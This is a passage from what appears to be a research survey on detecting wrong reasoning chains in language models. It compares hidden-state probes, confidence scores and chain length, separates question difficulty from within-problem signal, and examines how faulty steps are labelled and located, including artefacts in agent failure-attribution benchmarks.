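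Four tokens cannot contain much reasoning, but their hidden states also carry information about the question. Difficulty is easy to predict from such states. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), linear probes on four models' hidden states for a problem predicted how many tokens a Qwen model would need to solve it, with a rank correlation of 0.77 to 0.79.

David didn't include a question-only baseline, but the published solve rates are enough to calculate one. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so ranking every easy problem above every hard one gives a ROC-AUC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones, so it detected more than whether a problem was easy or hard. But the problems within each group still differ in difficulty, and one chain per problem isn't enough to tell how much of the remaining signal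 comes from the attempt rather than the problem.

The token limit may also have helped the probe. David capped every chain at 512 tokens, and 566 of the 1,500 reached that limit. If most of those had not yet given an answer, they would make up most of the roughly 620 wrong chains, and the probe would mainly be predicting which solutions are long.

### The same kind of probe within one problem

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, measured how well problem difficulty alone predicts whether a reasoning chain is right. The data were 192,315 public chains that DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 mathematics problems. Bulut scored each chain by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were right. For 92% of the problems there was only one other attempt, so the score was whether that attempt succeeded. The score uses no text from the chain or the question, yet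 it had a ROC-AUC of 0.873. On 64 graduate-level science questions with 256 attempts each from a Llama model, the ROC-AUC was 0.917.

Bulut reports that published probes on hidden states score between 0.79 and 0.95. The proxy therefore shows that difficulty can produce scores in that range, but it doesn't show that difficulty did so in any particular study, because the models and questions differ.

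Because the proxy leaves out each attempt's own result, it ranks every wrong attempt above every right attempt at the same question. If nine of ten attempts are right, for example, each right attempt gets a score of 8/9 and the wrong one gets 9/9. The proxy's within-problem AUC is therefore exactly zero. This is an artefact of the calculation, so 0.5 remains the right reference for a detector with no information about the attempt.

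To test David's result more directly, Bulut rebuilt the probe on 128 MATH problems, using 256 released chains per problem from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The pooled score used eight chains per problem. The within-problem score used all 256 chains for each of the 22 problems that had enough right and wrong answers. Those 22 problems accounted for 94% of the failures.

| Tokens read | Pooled ROC-AUC | Within-problem AUC (95% interval) |
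|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 8 | 0.678 | 0.481 (0.461 to 0.502) |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

The pooled score after four tokens nearly matches David's 0.84, while the within-problem score is at chance. This is the study's strongest evidence because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average effect in these data. Bulut interprets the fall in the pooled score as the prompt's influence fading as the model writes.

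Bulut's reconstruction doesn't reproduce all of David's results. David's pooled score stayed near 0.8 past 100 tokens, whereas Bulut's had dropped to 0.586 by the sixteenth token. The models differ, and David's 512-token limit may have kept the original score high. Bulut also had to recompute the hidden states with a compressed version of the model, whose most likely next token matched the released text 90.6% of the time.

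A probe trained across problems might miss a signal within individual problems, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state before training and tested the new probe on other problems. It was still at chance after four tokens but reached 0.556 after 32, with an interval of 0.522 to 0.588. Separate probes for each problem found a strong signal in three of the 22, with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These three problems had only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failing chains were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered with almost no reasoning. Bulut ran these checks after seeing the main results, so they are exploratory.

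Bulut also ran a preregistered test, fixing the features, model and success criterion before anyone looked at the test data. Gemma-4 E4B and the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 wrote chains for 89 MATH problems. The baseline predictor used the official difficulty level, the topic, five simple counts from the problem text and which model wrote the chain. A second predictor added 15 summary features of the first 512 tokens, including entropy, divergence between tokens and changes in the hidden states. On the test problems, adding these features raised the ROC-AUC from 0.828 to 0.853. The interval for the gain was −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is compatible with a small loss or a substantial improvement.

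The interval is wide because the test set had only 33 chains. For the 16 from Gemma, the baseline already ranked every chain correctly, so early features could not improve on it. For the 17 from Ministral, they raised the ROC-AUC from 0.69 to 0.76. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether early features help when a question's difficulty does not already predict the outcome. The early features lowered the score by 0.090 for a second outcome, whether the model could usually solve the problem from scratch within 4,096 tokens, but that interval also includes zero.

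### Confidence between and within questions

Zhou and colleagues applied the same separation to confidence scores. They ran five models with roughly 8 to 32 billion parameters on two years of AIME problems and the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond. One of their best-performing scores, the *logit gap*, requires no training. It is the difference between the logits of the most likely and twentieth most likely tokens, averaged over the chain.

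Averaged over models and data sets, the logit gap correctly ranked 58.3% of same-question pairs and 80.1% of different-question pairs. The pooled ROC-AUC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because 99.05% of all pairs came from different questions. Ranking every same-question pair correctly, with no other change, would have raised the pooled figure by only 0.004. The different-question figure was higher than the same-question figure in all 60 combinations of model, data set and confidence score, although the interval for the difference included zero in 13.

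Some of this gap comes from questions that a model always or never solves, which can only contribute different-question pairs. In a related test, Zhou and colleagues measured how often, of two questions, the one that the model solved more often also had the higher average confidence. Leaving out the questions that were always or never solved lowered this figure from 0.740 to 0.666. The within-problem AUC is 0.615 when every question counts equally, and the interval for the difference between 0.666 and 0.615 just includes zero. Confidence is thus particularly good at recognising questions that the model always or never solves, but it is less certain that it ranks the other questions better than it ranks answers to the same question.

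The two signals also appear at different places in a chain. The first 1,000 tokens ranked questions almost as well as any longer stretch. For ranking attempts at the same question, short openings were close to chance, and short windows at the end did better than openings of equal length. This helps explain why earlier studies of confidence disagreed about early and late tokens, since many of them measured a mixture of the two. As with NeuralConf, part of the late signal may come from the answer itself, whose tokens alone had a within-problem AUC of 0.633.

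### A looped model on logic questions

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that early hidden states can contain information about the attempt itself. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is *looped*, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. It answered synthetic logic questions with True, False or Unknown. Kirin's probe read the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding chains that had stated an answer by then.

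In a test with 599 questions, the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the chosen tokens. But a baseline using only prompt length and the number of proof steps scored 0.686. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions with longer proofs and put six facts about each question into the baseline, including which option was correct. The baseline scored 0.681 and the hidden states 0.683. Together they scored 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline alone, with an interval from −0.006 to +0.109. Whether the gain was significant depended on an arbitrary detail in how the software split the questions. When Kirin varied that detail, the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 runs.

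The probe did much better than the baseline at comparing attempts at the same question, so difficulty can't explain the result. It gave the correct chain the higher score in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. When Kirin scored every chain with a probe trained on other questions, the figure was 71% of 237 pairs.

Kirin then examined what the probe was detecting. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong chain gave its answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest. It seems to recognise chains that are about to answer too soon, much like the short failures in two of Bulut's problems. A simple classifier can also detect this from the visible text. Using word frequencies in the prompt and the same 48 tokens, it ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly.

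The finding may be specific to this task and model. The probe ranked 53% of same-question pairs correctly on GSM8K and 57% on a closely related version of Ouro, and both intervals include chance. Those tests had few questions with both right and wrong answers, so they don't rule out a signal.

### What a difficulty signal is good for

A detector that only recognises hard questions can still be useful. A service could send those questions to a stronger model, use more computation on them or ask a person to check the answers. Zhou and colleagues varied the computation by sampling chains for each question until 32 had confident openings or the total reached 256, so easy questions needed fewer chains. This generated 82% fewer tokens than always sampling 256 chains, while majority-vote accuracy fell only from 78.71% to 78.44%. Weighting the votes by confidence over the last 500 tokens then raised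 accuracy to 79.54%. That gain depends on comparing attempts at the same question, and it appeared in four of the five models.

Bulut accepts that difficulty signals are useful for routing, but also cites DeepConf's selection among chains for the same question as an example of exploiting difficulty. It can't be one, because the question is equally difficult for every chain. If the selection helps, it must depend on differences between the chains.

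The null results also cover only part of the field. Bulut's models had roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, and the probes read at most the first 2,048 tokens. Zhang and colleagues placed their probes at intermediate answers, where the model has already done some work that could be right or wrong. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem test would considerably lower those probes' scores, but did not run either on Zhang and colleagues' data. ReasonOps did better than chance at telling correct from incorrect finished attempts at the same question, as did the graph detector of Banfi and colleagues when the attempts came from a single model.

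Some researchers control for difficulty by testing each difficulty level separately. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares a probe with a language model's own verdict on MATH answers and reports a higher ROC-AUC for the probe in all 15 combinations of three models and five levels, by 0.021 to 0.188. The probe's advantage is therefore not limited to easy problems. Testing by level is a weaker control than comparing attempts at the same problem, because each level contains hundreds of problems, and some are much harder for a given model than others.

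Within-problem tests need many samples and can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. This left Bulut with 22 of 128 problems and Kirin with 43 questions for the main comparison. The tests therefore measure a detector's performance on questions near the limit of the model's ability. They exclude errors on questions that the model always gets wrong, such as a misconception that affects every attempt.

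### Chain length across questions

Chain length, the simplest measurement of a chain, can match trained detectors on mathematics. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) sampled eight chains per problem from eight model configurations on five benchmarks. Ranking chains from shortest to longest gave a ROC-AUC of 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500. The best detector in EvalQReason reached 0.90 on the same problems, but with different language models.

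These scores are high mainly because they compare chains across problems, and harder problems take longer to solve. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025), wrong answers to MATH problems averaged more than 6,000 tokens and right ones fewer than 3,000. *U-Space* (2026) found that the median wrong chain was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one on four benchmarks, but that the distributions overlapped too much for length to reliably show whether a single chain was wrong.

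Length works less well on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi's scores ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on three sets of open-ended mathematics problems and from 0.521 to 0.798 on two multiple-choice sets. One reason is that lengths vary less from one multiple-choice question to the next. Lucky guesses, which may also have weakened EvalQReason's results on MedQA, limit every detector too. If a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance c of being right, its accuracy is a = K + (1 − K)c. Even a perfect detector would rank lucky guesses above wrong answers only half the time, so the highest possible ROC-AUC is:

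ceiling = K/a + ½ (1 − K)c/a

For Gemma-3-12B on GPQA-Diamond, accuracy was 0.386 and c was 0.25, so K is about 0.18 and the ceiling is about 0.735. More than half of its right answers would be guesses.

Researchers disagree about whether length becomes informative only after a model has been trained to reason at length. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that such training fundamentally changes the relation between length and accuracy. According to Althoubi, that work found a ROC-AUC of 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, mostly on knowledge and multiple-choice questions. Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500, where the average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for the others. The highest score came from Gemma-3-27B, which was not trained to reason at length. Question format could explain why the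 results differ, because open-ended mathematics produces a wide range of lengths in any model.

### Length between attempts at one question

Length still predicts errors when difficulty is fixed, as in Mallappa's within-problem tests, but less strongly. Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, sampled 20 chains per question and compared the shortest, the longest and a random one. The table gives their average accuracy on three 30-problem mathematics competitions.

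| Model | Shortest chain | Random chain | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 Nemotron Super (49B) | 63.4% | 47.7% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (32B) | 60.0% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| QwQ (32B) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (670B) | 83.3% | 78.2% | 58.9% |

The longest chain did much worse than a random one for all four models, but the shortest was sometimes only slightly better than a random one, by two problems out of 90 for QwQ. On GPQA-Diamond, the shortest chain beat a random one by at most four points and did slightly worse for the largest model. Length is therefore more useful for identifying chains to distrust than for picking the best one. Hassid and colleagues also found that harder questions still needed longer chains, so a single length limit for all questions would work poorly.

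In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) studied ten reasoning models, with 16 chains per question. They subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness before correlating the two. For most models, shorter chains were more often correct, mainly on the harder mathematics problems. For most models, they also drew the 16 chains at four sampling temperatures, which control how randomly the model chooses tokens. If higher temperatures make chains both longer and less accurate, temperature would account for some of the correlation.

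Feng and colleagues think that length matters because long chains contain more abandoned attempts. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet turn each chain into a graph, mark the failed branches and compute the share of steps in them. This share predicted errors for all ten models on both mathematics and science questions, but length did not do so as consistently. Choosing the chain with the lowest share from 64 candidates for each AIME problem raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing at random.

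Feng and colleagues also removed failed branches from reasoning chains that had reached wrong answers, then let the models continue from the shortened text. For DeepSeek-R1, removing the first failed branch raised the success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%, and removing the last raised it from 9.7% to 23.8%. They conclude that failed attempts bias the reasoning that follows. The experiment probably overstates this effect because it edited only chains that had ended wrongly. Such chains have usually got worse along the way, so returning to an earlier point would tend to help even if failed branches did no harm on average.

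### How length can mislead

Very short chains can also be a bad sign. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) rescaled the lengths of chains for each AIME problem and found that accuracy rose with length to a peak, then fell. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found the peak near or just below the average length of a question's correct chains, on questions that the model could solve only some of the time. A peak there is partly a result of defining length relative to the correct chains, especially when a question has few correct chains. Still, the pattern fits the hasty errors that Kirin and Bulut observed. A detector that always scores shorter chains as better would give its best scores to chains with those errors.

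Token limits can create a false link between length and error, because a chain that reaches the limit before finishing usually counts as wrong. In a severe case that Kirin found on GSM8K, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct with a limit of 224 tokens, while 94.2% of the answers that the software could read were correct with a limit of 448. Many labels under the shorter limit reflected only whether the chain fit within it.

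The grader can introduce a similar error. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that grading mistakes unrelated to the detector's score pull its measured ROC-AUC towards 0.5 but leave the expected ranking of detectors unchanged. But if a grader tends to reject long answers whether or not they are right, a length-based detector scores higher because it predicts the grader's mistakes. Althoubi mostly avoided this problem by requiring exact matches, but counted answers in an unreadable format as wrong, and these tended to be longer.

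Some features indirectly measure length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" in Qwen3-8B's chains on MATH-500 gave a ROC-AUC of 0.807. After Althoubi removed the part of the count that length could predict, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.474. Any total or maximum over a chain can also reflect length, so a detector should at least outperform one that uses only length.

Removing the effect of length can discard real evidence, though, because a model may write more when it has made a mistake and is trying to repair it. Researchers can report scores for length alone, for the detector alone and for the two together, all within the same problem, so that they don't have to decide in advance which part of the link between length and errors is spurious.

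## Finding the faulty step: tests against rollouts and step labels

A detector can predict that a chain will end in a wrong answer without locating the error. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe that read only the first step's hidden state had a ROC-AUC of 0.787, slightly above the 0.754 from the last step alone. Evidence present after the first step can't identify a later step as the mistake, and much of it may come from the difficulty of the question. To test whether a detector can locate the faulty step, researchers need labels for positions within the chain. Two studies from 2026 trained detectors on such labels, but they defined the faulty step differently and came to different conclusions.

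### Three ways for a chain to fail

Subhnil and colleagues used rollouts to define the faulty step. Two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote 144,000 chains for 35,854 hard mathematics problems. About 80% of the smaller model's chains and 83% of the larger model's were correct. The researchers cut every wrong chain near its start and then after every second step, and measured the success rate of 8 or 16 rollouts from each cut.

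A success rate can fall and then recover. The researchers therefore assign each step a *best reachable value*, the highest success rate at that step or any later one:

V*_t = max V_t′ over all t′ ≥ t

Here V_t′ is the success rate after step t′. The best reachable value cannot rise along a chain, and recovery counts as lost at the first step where that value is 0.1 or less. This gives three types of failure, illustrated with invented success rates.

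| Type of failure | Start | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Recovery lost at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never solvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | the start |
| Lost at one step | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | step 6 |
| Still solvable at the end | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | no step |

In the chain that is lost at one step, the zero after step 2 doesn't count, because half of the continuations from step 4 succeed. The loss could also have happened at step 5, which wasn't tested.

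In a capability gap, the chain is never solvable, for example because the problem needs a theorem that the model doesn't know. In a PIT, the chain is lost at one step, as when the model sets up the right equation, makes a sign error and never questions it. In a near miss, the chain is still solvable at the end, as when the model does the work correctly but misstates the result, so another attempt at the ending would often succeed.

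The published counts imply that 53% of the larger model's wrong chains were never solvable in this test, 38% became unsolvable at one step and 9% were still solvable at the end. For the smaller model, the shares were 56%, 39% and 5%. Some of the "never solvable" problems may only have needed more tokens, because each continuation could have at most 4,096, while the original chains could have about 16,000.

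### Which failures the probe misses

The main probe is a causal transformer that reads two layers of hidden states at each step. It was trained with each chain's final-answer label copied to every step. At the end of a chain, it distinguished right chains from wrong ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.81 for both models. Boosted trees trained on eleven text features scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The features include how often the model checks its work or backtracks, where the answer appears, and the number and length of sentences.

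The probe's lead of about 0.035 is statistically clear but smaller than the researchers' preset margin of 0.05. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their ROC-AUC by about 0.04, so the two detectors aren't redundant. These scores compare chains across problems, so problem difficulty contributes to them. After the researchers removed the effects of difficulty, chain length and three other variables, the probe scored 0.73 and 0.72.

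They then counted how often the probe missed each type of failure. A miss was a wrong chain that the probe gave at least a 50% chance of being right.

| Model | Never solvable | Lost at one step | Still solvable at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71.7% | 71.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7% | 81.5% | 46.6% |

The miss rates are high partly because of the 50% cutoff. Most chains were right, so a well-calibrated probe needs strong evidence to put the chance of success below 50%. The rates imply that the probe caught only about 22% of the larger model's wrong chains. A higher cutoff would catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

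The difference between types doesn't depend on the cutoff. With the larger model, the probe scored a chain lost at one step higher than a still-solvable one in 76% of pairs, possibly because a model often follows a wrong branch as confidently as a right one, while a chain that could still end up right or wrong looks less settled. After controlling for length, difficulty, answer position and the best reachable value at the start, the miss rates still differed by 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller.

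A different training design reversed the order. Subhnil and colleagues trained another probe on the same hidden states, using final-answer labels for correct chains and rollout success rates for incorrect ones. With the larger model, this probe gave the lost chain the higher score in only 40% of pairs. They think the new labels caused the reversal, because a still-solvable chain by definition has a higher success rate at its end. But the probes also differed in how they weighted steps, how long they trained and whether they could use later steps, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. It does show that one probe's ranking of failures can't be taken as the model's own assessment of them.

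When a chain is wrong, it may be more useful to know whether the problem is worth another attempt or needs a stronger model. The main probe is little help here because it missed never-solvable chains and chains lost at one step about equally often. A separate classifier, which used transcoder features from one failed chain per problem, told the two types apart with a ROC-AUC of 0.72 for the larger model and 0.67 for the smaller. The best of twelve baselines without hidden states scored 0.67 and 0.62.

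### A rule that uses only chain length

Recovery tended to be lost late, at a median of 70% of the way through the chain for the smaller model and 75% for the larger. Subhnil and colleagues turned this pattern into a *length rule*, which always picks a step at the same relative depth. If that depth is 0.75, the rule picks step 18 of a 25-step chain, because 0.75 × 24 = 18. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the labelled step, so here the label must be between steps 16 and 20, inclusive.

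The most direct competitor was a bidirectional transformer trained to point to the step where recovery was lost. On 2,289 test chains from the smaller model, its ten training runs found 46.3% of the labelled steps on average, and none did better than the length rule, which found 46.9%. For the larger model, the researchers tested only a probe trained to predict success rates. It found 42.9% of the labelled steps, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

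The pointing probes learned something beyond length. In about a third of the chains, either the probe or the rule was right but not both, and each was right about equally often. The average of five of the probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 5.0. A second set of five, trained with different weights on the types of failure, gained 1.7 points, but that interval included zero.

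Subhnil and colleagues name two limits of the localization result, one of which is the padding error described above. The software did not allow for padding, so it took hidden states from up to 512 tokens too early. They did not repeat the tests with corrected positions.

The labels are also noisy, which the researchers consider the bigger problem. If a partial chain has a true success rate of 20%, four independent continuations all fail 41% of the time, and eight all fail 17% of the time. The researchers labelled 815 of the smaller model's lost chains twice, with different numbers of rollouts, and the two rounds disagreed about the type of failure in 84 of them. Nobody knows how high a perfect detector would score against such labels. The result therefore applies only to these probes and labels, and a better probe might still find the faulty step.

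Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, found a useful position signal. They trained a network with 130,000 weights to choose where to cut a failed chain so that the model could try again from there. The network reads the chain through a separate 600-million-parameter language model and was rewarded in training for the share of new continuations that reached the right answer. With the full method, accuracy averaged 55.3% over four models and six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.1% for ordinary sampling.

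Much of that gain may come from other parts of the method, which also inserts a new user message, "Resolve this concisely", and uses a second detector to decide which chains to cut. The learned cuts did beat cuts chosen by simple rules, but choosing a cut is easier than finding an error, because any point before the error may work.

### Two definitions of the faulty step

The step at which recovery is lost can differ from the first invalid step. In the chain 12, 18, 2 about Ana's change, the first invalid step is the second one, where 12 + 5 becomes 18. Suppose that half of the continuations from there correct the error, but almost none do once the model has written "20 − 18 = 2". Recovery is then lost at the third step, although its subtraction is correct. If many continuations still corrected the error after the last step, the chain would contain an invalid step, but recovery would never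 be lost.

A model can also lose the ability to recover before it writes anything false. For example, it might rewrite an equation correctly, but in a form that it can't solve. All continuations from that point fail, but the first false statement comes later, when the model tries to force a solution. Zhu and colleagues resampled failed chains from the last valid step before the error and found that just over 20% could still reach a right answer. In most of the others, the model probably either could no longer recover by that step or could never solve the problem, although a small number of samples can miss a rare success.

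The two studies also report different positions. Most first invalid steps in Zhu and colleagues' chains came in the first 30%, whereas recovery in Subhnil and colleagues' chains was typically lost 70–75% of the way through. The second study used larger models and different problems, so the different definitions may not explain the whole gap.

Some work treats the first wrong step and the step where the model stops recovering as the same target. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) looks for the "first error" with rollouts and a binary search. It tests the middle of a chain, then repeats the test in whichever half contains the drop in success. This takes about six tests for a chain of 64 steps, but it finds the step where the model stops recovering, which may come after the first error. Rollouts can pass wrong steps that the model later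 corrects. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that they can also mark a right step as wrong when the model fails for another reason.

The choice of label affects what a detector learns. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) labelled the same 860,000 chains twice, once with rollouts and once with a language model judging each step, then trained a process reward model on each set. For finding the first error on ProcessBench, the average F1 was 40.1 with rollout labels, 46.5 with the judge's labels, and 56.5 for a third model trained on about 264,000 human-labelled examples. For choosing the best of eight answers, the order was reversed, with scores of 65.9 for rollout labels, 65.3 for the judge's labels and 64.9 for human labels, though these differences are small. The rollouts and the judge agreed on the location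 of the error in only about 40% of the chains.

Step labels are also noisy, as the disagreements over the physics chains showed. Counting near misses as agreement removes only part of the noise. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators chose exactly the same first false step in 43.4% of comparisons and agreed to within one step in 64.3%.

### Movement through hidden-state space

Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, report much better results for locating the first invalid step. They treat the hidden states of successive steps as a path and look for where it suddenly leaves the region that correct steps occupy. CRV and the streaming probes score single steps, but these detectors also have to identify the first wrong one. They built a *teacher* detector, which uses step labels even at test time, and a *student* detector, which doesn't.

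The teacher averages the hidden states within each step and then rescales them:

h̃_t = (h_t − m) / (s + ε)

Here m is the average of the chain's correct steps, s is their spread, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The teacher then projects the result onto 16 directions, the top eigenvectors of this matrix:

M = (μ_1 − μ_0)(μ_1 − μ_0)ᵀ + C_1 − αC_0

μ_1 and C_1 are the mean and covariance of the rescaled states at first errors (with a small weight for the steps after them), and μ_0 and C_0 are those at correct steps. This method, *contrastive PCA*, favours directions in which errors stand out and correct steps vary little. The teacher measures each step's position in this space, how far it moved from the previous step, and how abruptly the movement changed. If four steps lie at 0, 1, 2 and 6 along one direction, the movements are 1, 1 and 4, and the last one exceeds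 the one before it by 3. A small feed-forward network turns these measurements into the probability that the step is wrong.

The student is a bidirectional LSTM that reads the raw hidden states and learns from the step labels and the teacher's probabilities. For both detectors, the predicted first error is the first step whose score crosses a threshold. The table gives ROC-AUC for detecting wrong steps, then accuracy at identifying the first error. PRM800K contains human-labelled mathematics solutions, while HaluEval and TruthfulQA mainly test for false or unsupported statements.

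| Detector | ProcessBench | PRM800K | HaluEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher (needs labels) | 0.910 / 68.7% | 0.985 / 88.4% | 0.940 / 68.7% | 0.960 / 93.2% |
| Student | 0.750 / 34.4% | 0.998 / 92.9% | 0.884 / 78.6% | 0.965 / 96.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.678 / 24.4% | 0.913 / 68.8% | 0.786 / 68.7% | 0.900 / 89.3% |
| Token entropy | 0.571 / 46.3% | 0.545 / 43.8% | 0.508 / 42.3% | 0.644 / 68.5% |

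The teacher's scores can't count as detection, because its inputs depend on the labels. If a chain has only one correct step, m is that step's own vector, so the step becomes exactly zero. The spread s is also zero, so dividing by ε makes the values of all the other steps enormous. A classifier could then pick out the correct step without any information about the reasoning. The effect is weaker with more correct steps, but it doesn't disappear. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that the teacher isn't usable as a detector and present it as an upper bound on the signal in the hidden states. But the teacher's scores overstate that signal if part of it comes from the labels.

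The student is a real detector, and its results are mixed. Alvarez and Baheri write that both models beat the baselines when trained and tested on the same data. The student did so on ROC-AUC, but on ProcessBench it identified the first error less often than token entropy did. If error-free chains count towards this accuracy, a method that rarely flags an error gets many of them right, which might explain entropy's high score.

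The student was nearly perfect on PRM800K, but not when Alvarez and Baheri trained it only on the other three data sets. Its accuracy at naming the first error on PRM800K then fell from 92.9% to 9.7%, and its ROC-AUC was 0.513. In tests across models, the student had a ROC-AUC of about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on the other two. This drop is unsurprising because the same coordinate can mean different things in different models' hidden states.

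The teacher's ROC-AUC stayed above 0.90 across models, but its rescaling uses labels from the chain being tested, which makes transfer much easier. When the teacher was trained only on the other data sets, its ROC-AUC fell to 0.592 on ProcessBench and 0.690 on PRM800K. The paper proves that the first error can be located with high probability, but the proof assumes that the error moves the hidden states clearly further than any earlier correct step does. The experiments need to test whether real errors do this.

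The study also lacks a position-only baseline like the length rule. A bidirectional LSTM can infer how far each step is from both ends of a chain. If errors in a data set tend to occur at a particular distance from the end, the student could find many of them without detecting anything wrong in the reasoning.

### Labels that can be guessed from the format

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that simple rules found almost every labelled error. The audit covers logs from AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and sees their results. One set has 311 logs, each with 30 steps, of an agent carrying out household tasks in a text game. Each run in the benchmark, Who&When Pro, has an error deliberately inserted at one step, and a judge has to name that step.

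Xu and Gao trained a logistic regression on word counts from single steps. It scored each step separately, without using the task or the rest of the log, and the step with the highest score was the prediction. The prediction matched the labelled step in all 311 logs. Without the agent's written reasoning, accuracy fell to 21.2%.

In one log, the agent is looking for a book and writes that "the book has been accounted for", although it has just found another drawer empty. A reader has to check the earlier steps to see that this is false, but the classifier found the error without them. Its most heavily weighted words include "already", "now" and "keeps". Deleting recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" and retraining lowered its accuracy only to 98.4%. The wording may reflect how the benchmark's makers inserted the errors, or it may make the mistakes obvious to any careful reader. Xu and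 Gao's tests don't distinguish these explanations.

The logs also contain a cue that the classifier couldn't use. After inserting an error, the benchmark's software resumed the run without recording any more reasoning. Choosing the last step that contains reasoning therefore gives the labelled step in 310 of the 311 logs (99.7%), regardless of the wording. In another set of 3,276 logs, reasoning almost always continued to the end, and the word classifier still found 95.2% of the errors, so wording is a strong cue even when the reasoning doesn't stop after the error.

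Models trained on these labels learned to rely on where the reasoning stops. GPT-4.1, with no special training, identified the faulty step in 58.8% of the 311 logs, while fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters scored 99.7% to 100%. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the error and left the error unchanged. Accuracy fell by 98 to 99 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model and by 31 to 36 for the larger one. It fell by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and by 9.0 for the word classifier, whose input doesn't show where reasoning stops. An ordinary test set drawn from the same benchmark would not have revealed this weakness, because the cue works there too.

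On other agent benchmarks, a step's position alone can be enough to find the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 96% of the time on a set of retail tasks. Many of those failures are omissions, where the agent never does something it should have, and the labels place the error at the point where it gave up. A judging model did better after being told about this convention, so some of its earlier errors came from using a different definition of the decisive step.

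Inserted errors can also make hidden-state probes look better than they are. Xu and Gao tested a linear probe on the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, using a benchmark with 108 inserted errors and 55 natural ones. The probe identified the right step for 77.8% of the inserted errors but only 30.9% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% and 54.5%. The probe was the most accurate of six methods overall only because about two thirds of the errors were inserted. The type of task may explain part of the probe's gap between inserted and natural errors, since all the coding failures were inserted and most of the natural errors came from agent tasks. Among the 68 agent-task failures, the gap shrank from 46.9 to 8.5 percentage points, with an interval that included zero.

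## Transfer to other tasks and models, and practical use

In practice, a detector has to score reasoning chains on unlabelled questions, and the chains often come from a newer language model than the one that generated the detector's training data. Some of the detectors described above perform poorly under such changes. CRV mostly fell below simple baselines when its training and test tasks differed, and the probes that Zhang and colleagues trained on mathematics did much worse on logic questions.

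### New questions

Althoubi also measured how the performance of several signals changes between MATH-500 and four other benchmarks, using the chains that eight model configurations wrote for the length tests, eight chains per problem. Two of the four benchmarks are sets of competition problems (AIME and AMC), and two are multiple-choice exams (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). The table shows the change in ROC-AUC from MATH-500 to those four benchmarks pooled.

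| Signal | Best change | Worst change | Configurations in which it got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain length | −0.079 | −0.220 | 8 of 8 |
| Agreement among the eight chains | +0.007 | −0.167 | 7 of 8 |
| Probe on the last token | +0.152 | −0.211 | 6 of 8 |
| Log-probability | +0.146 | −0.013 | 1 of 8 |

Length, which scored 0.838 to 0.929 on MATH-500, dropped the most in six of the eight configurations. Ranking chains by length requires no training, so overfitting can't explain the drop. The answer format probably explains much of it, because two of the four new benchmarks are multiple choice, where length works less well.

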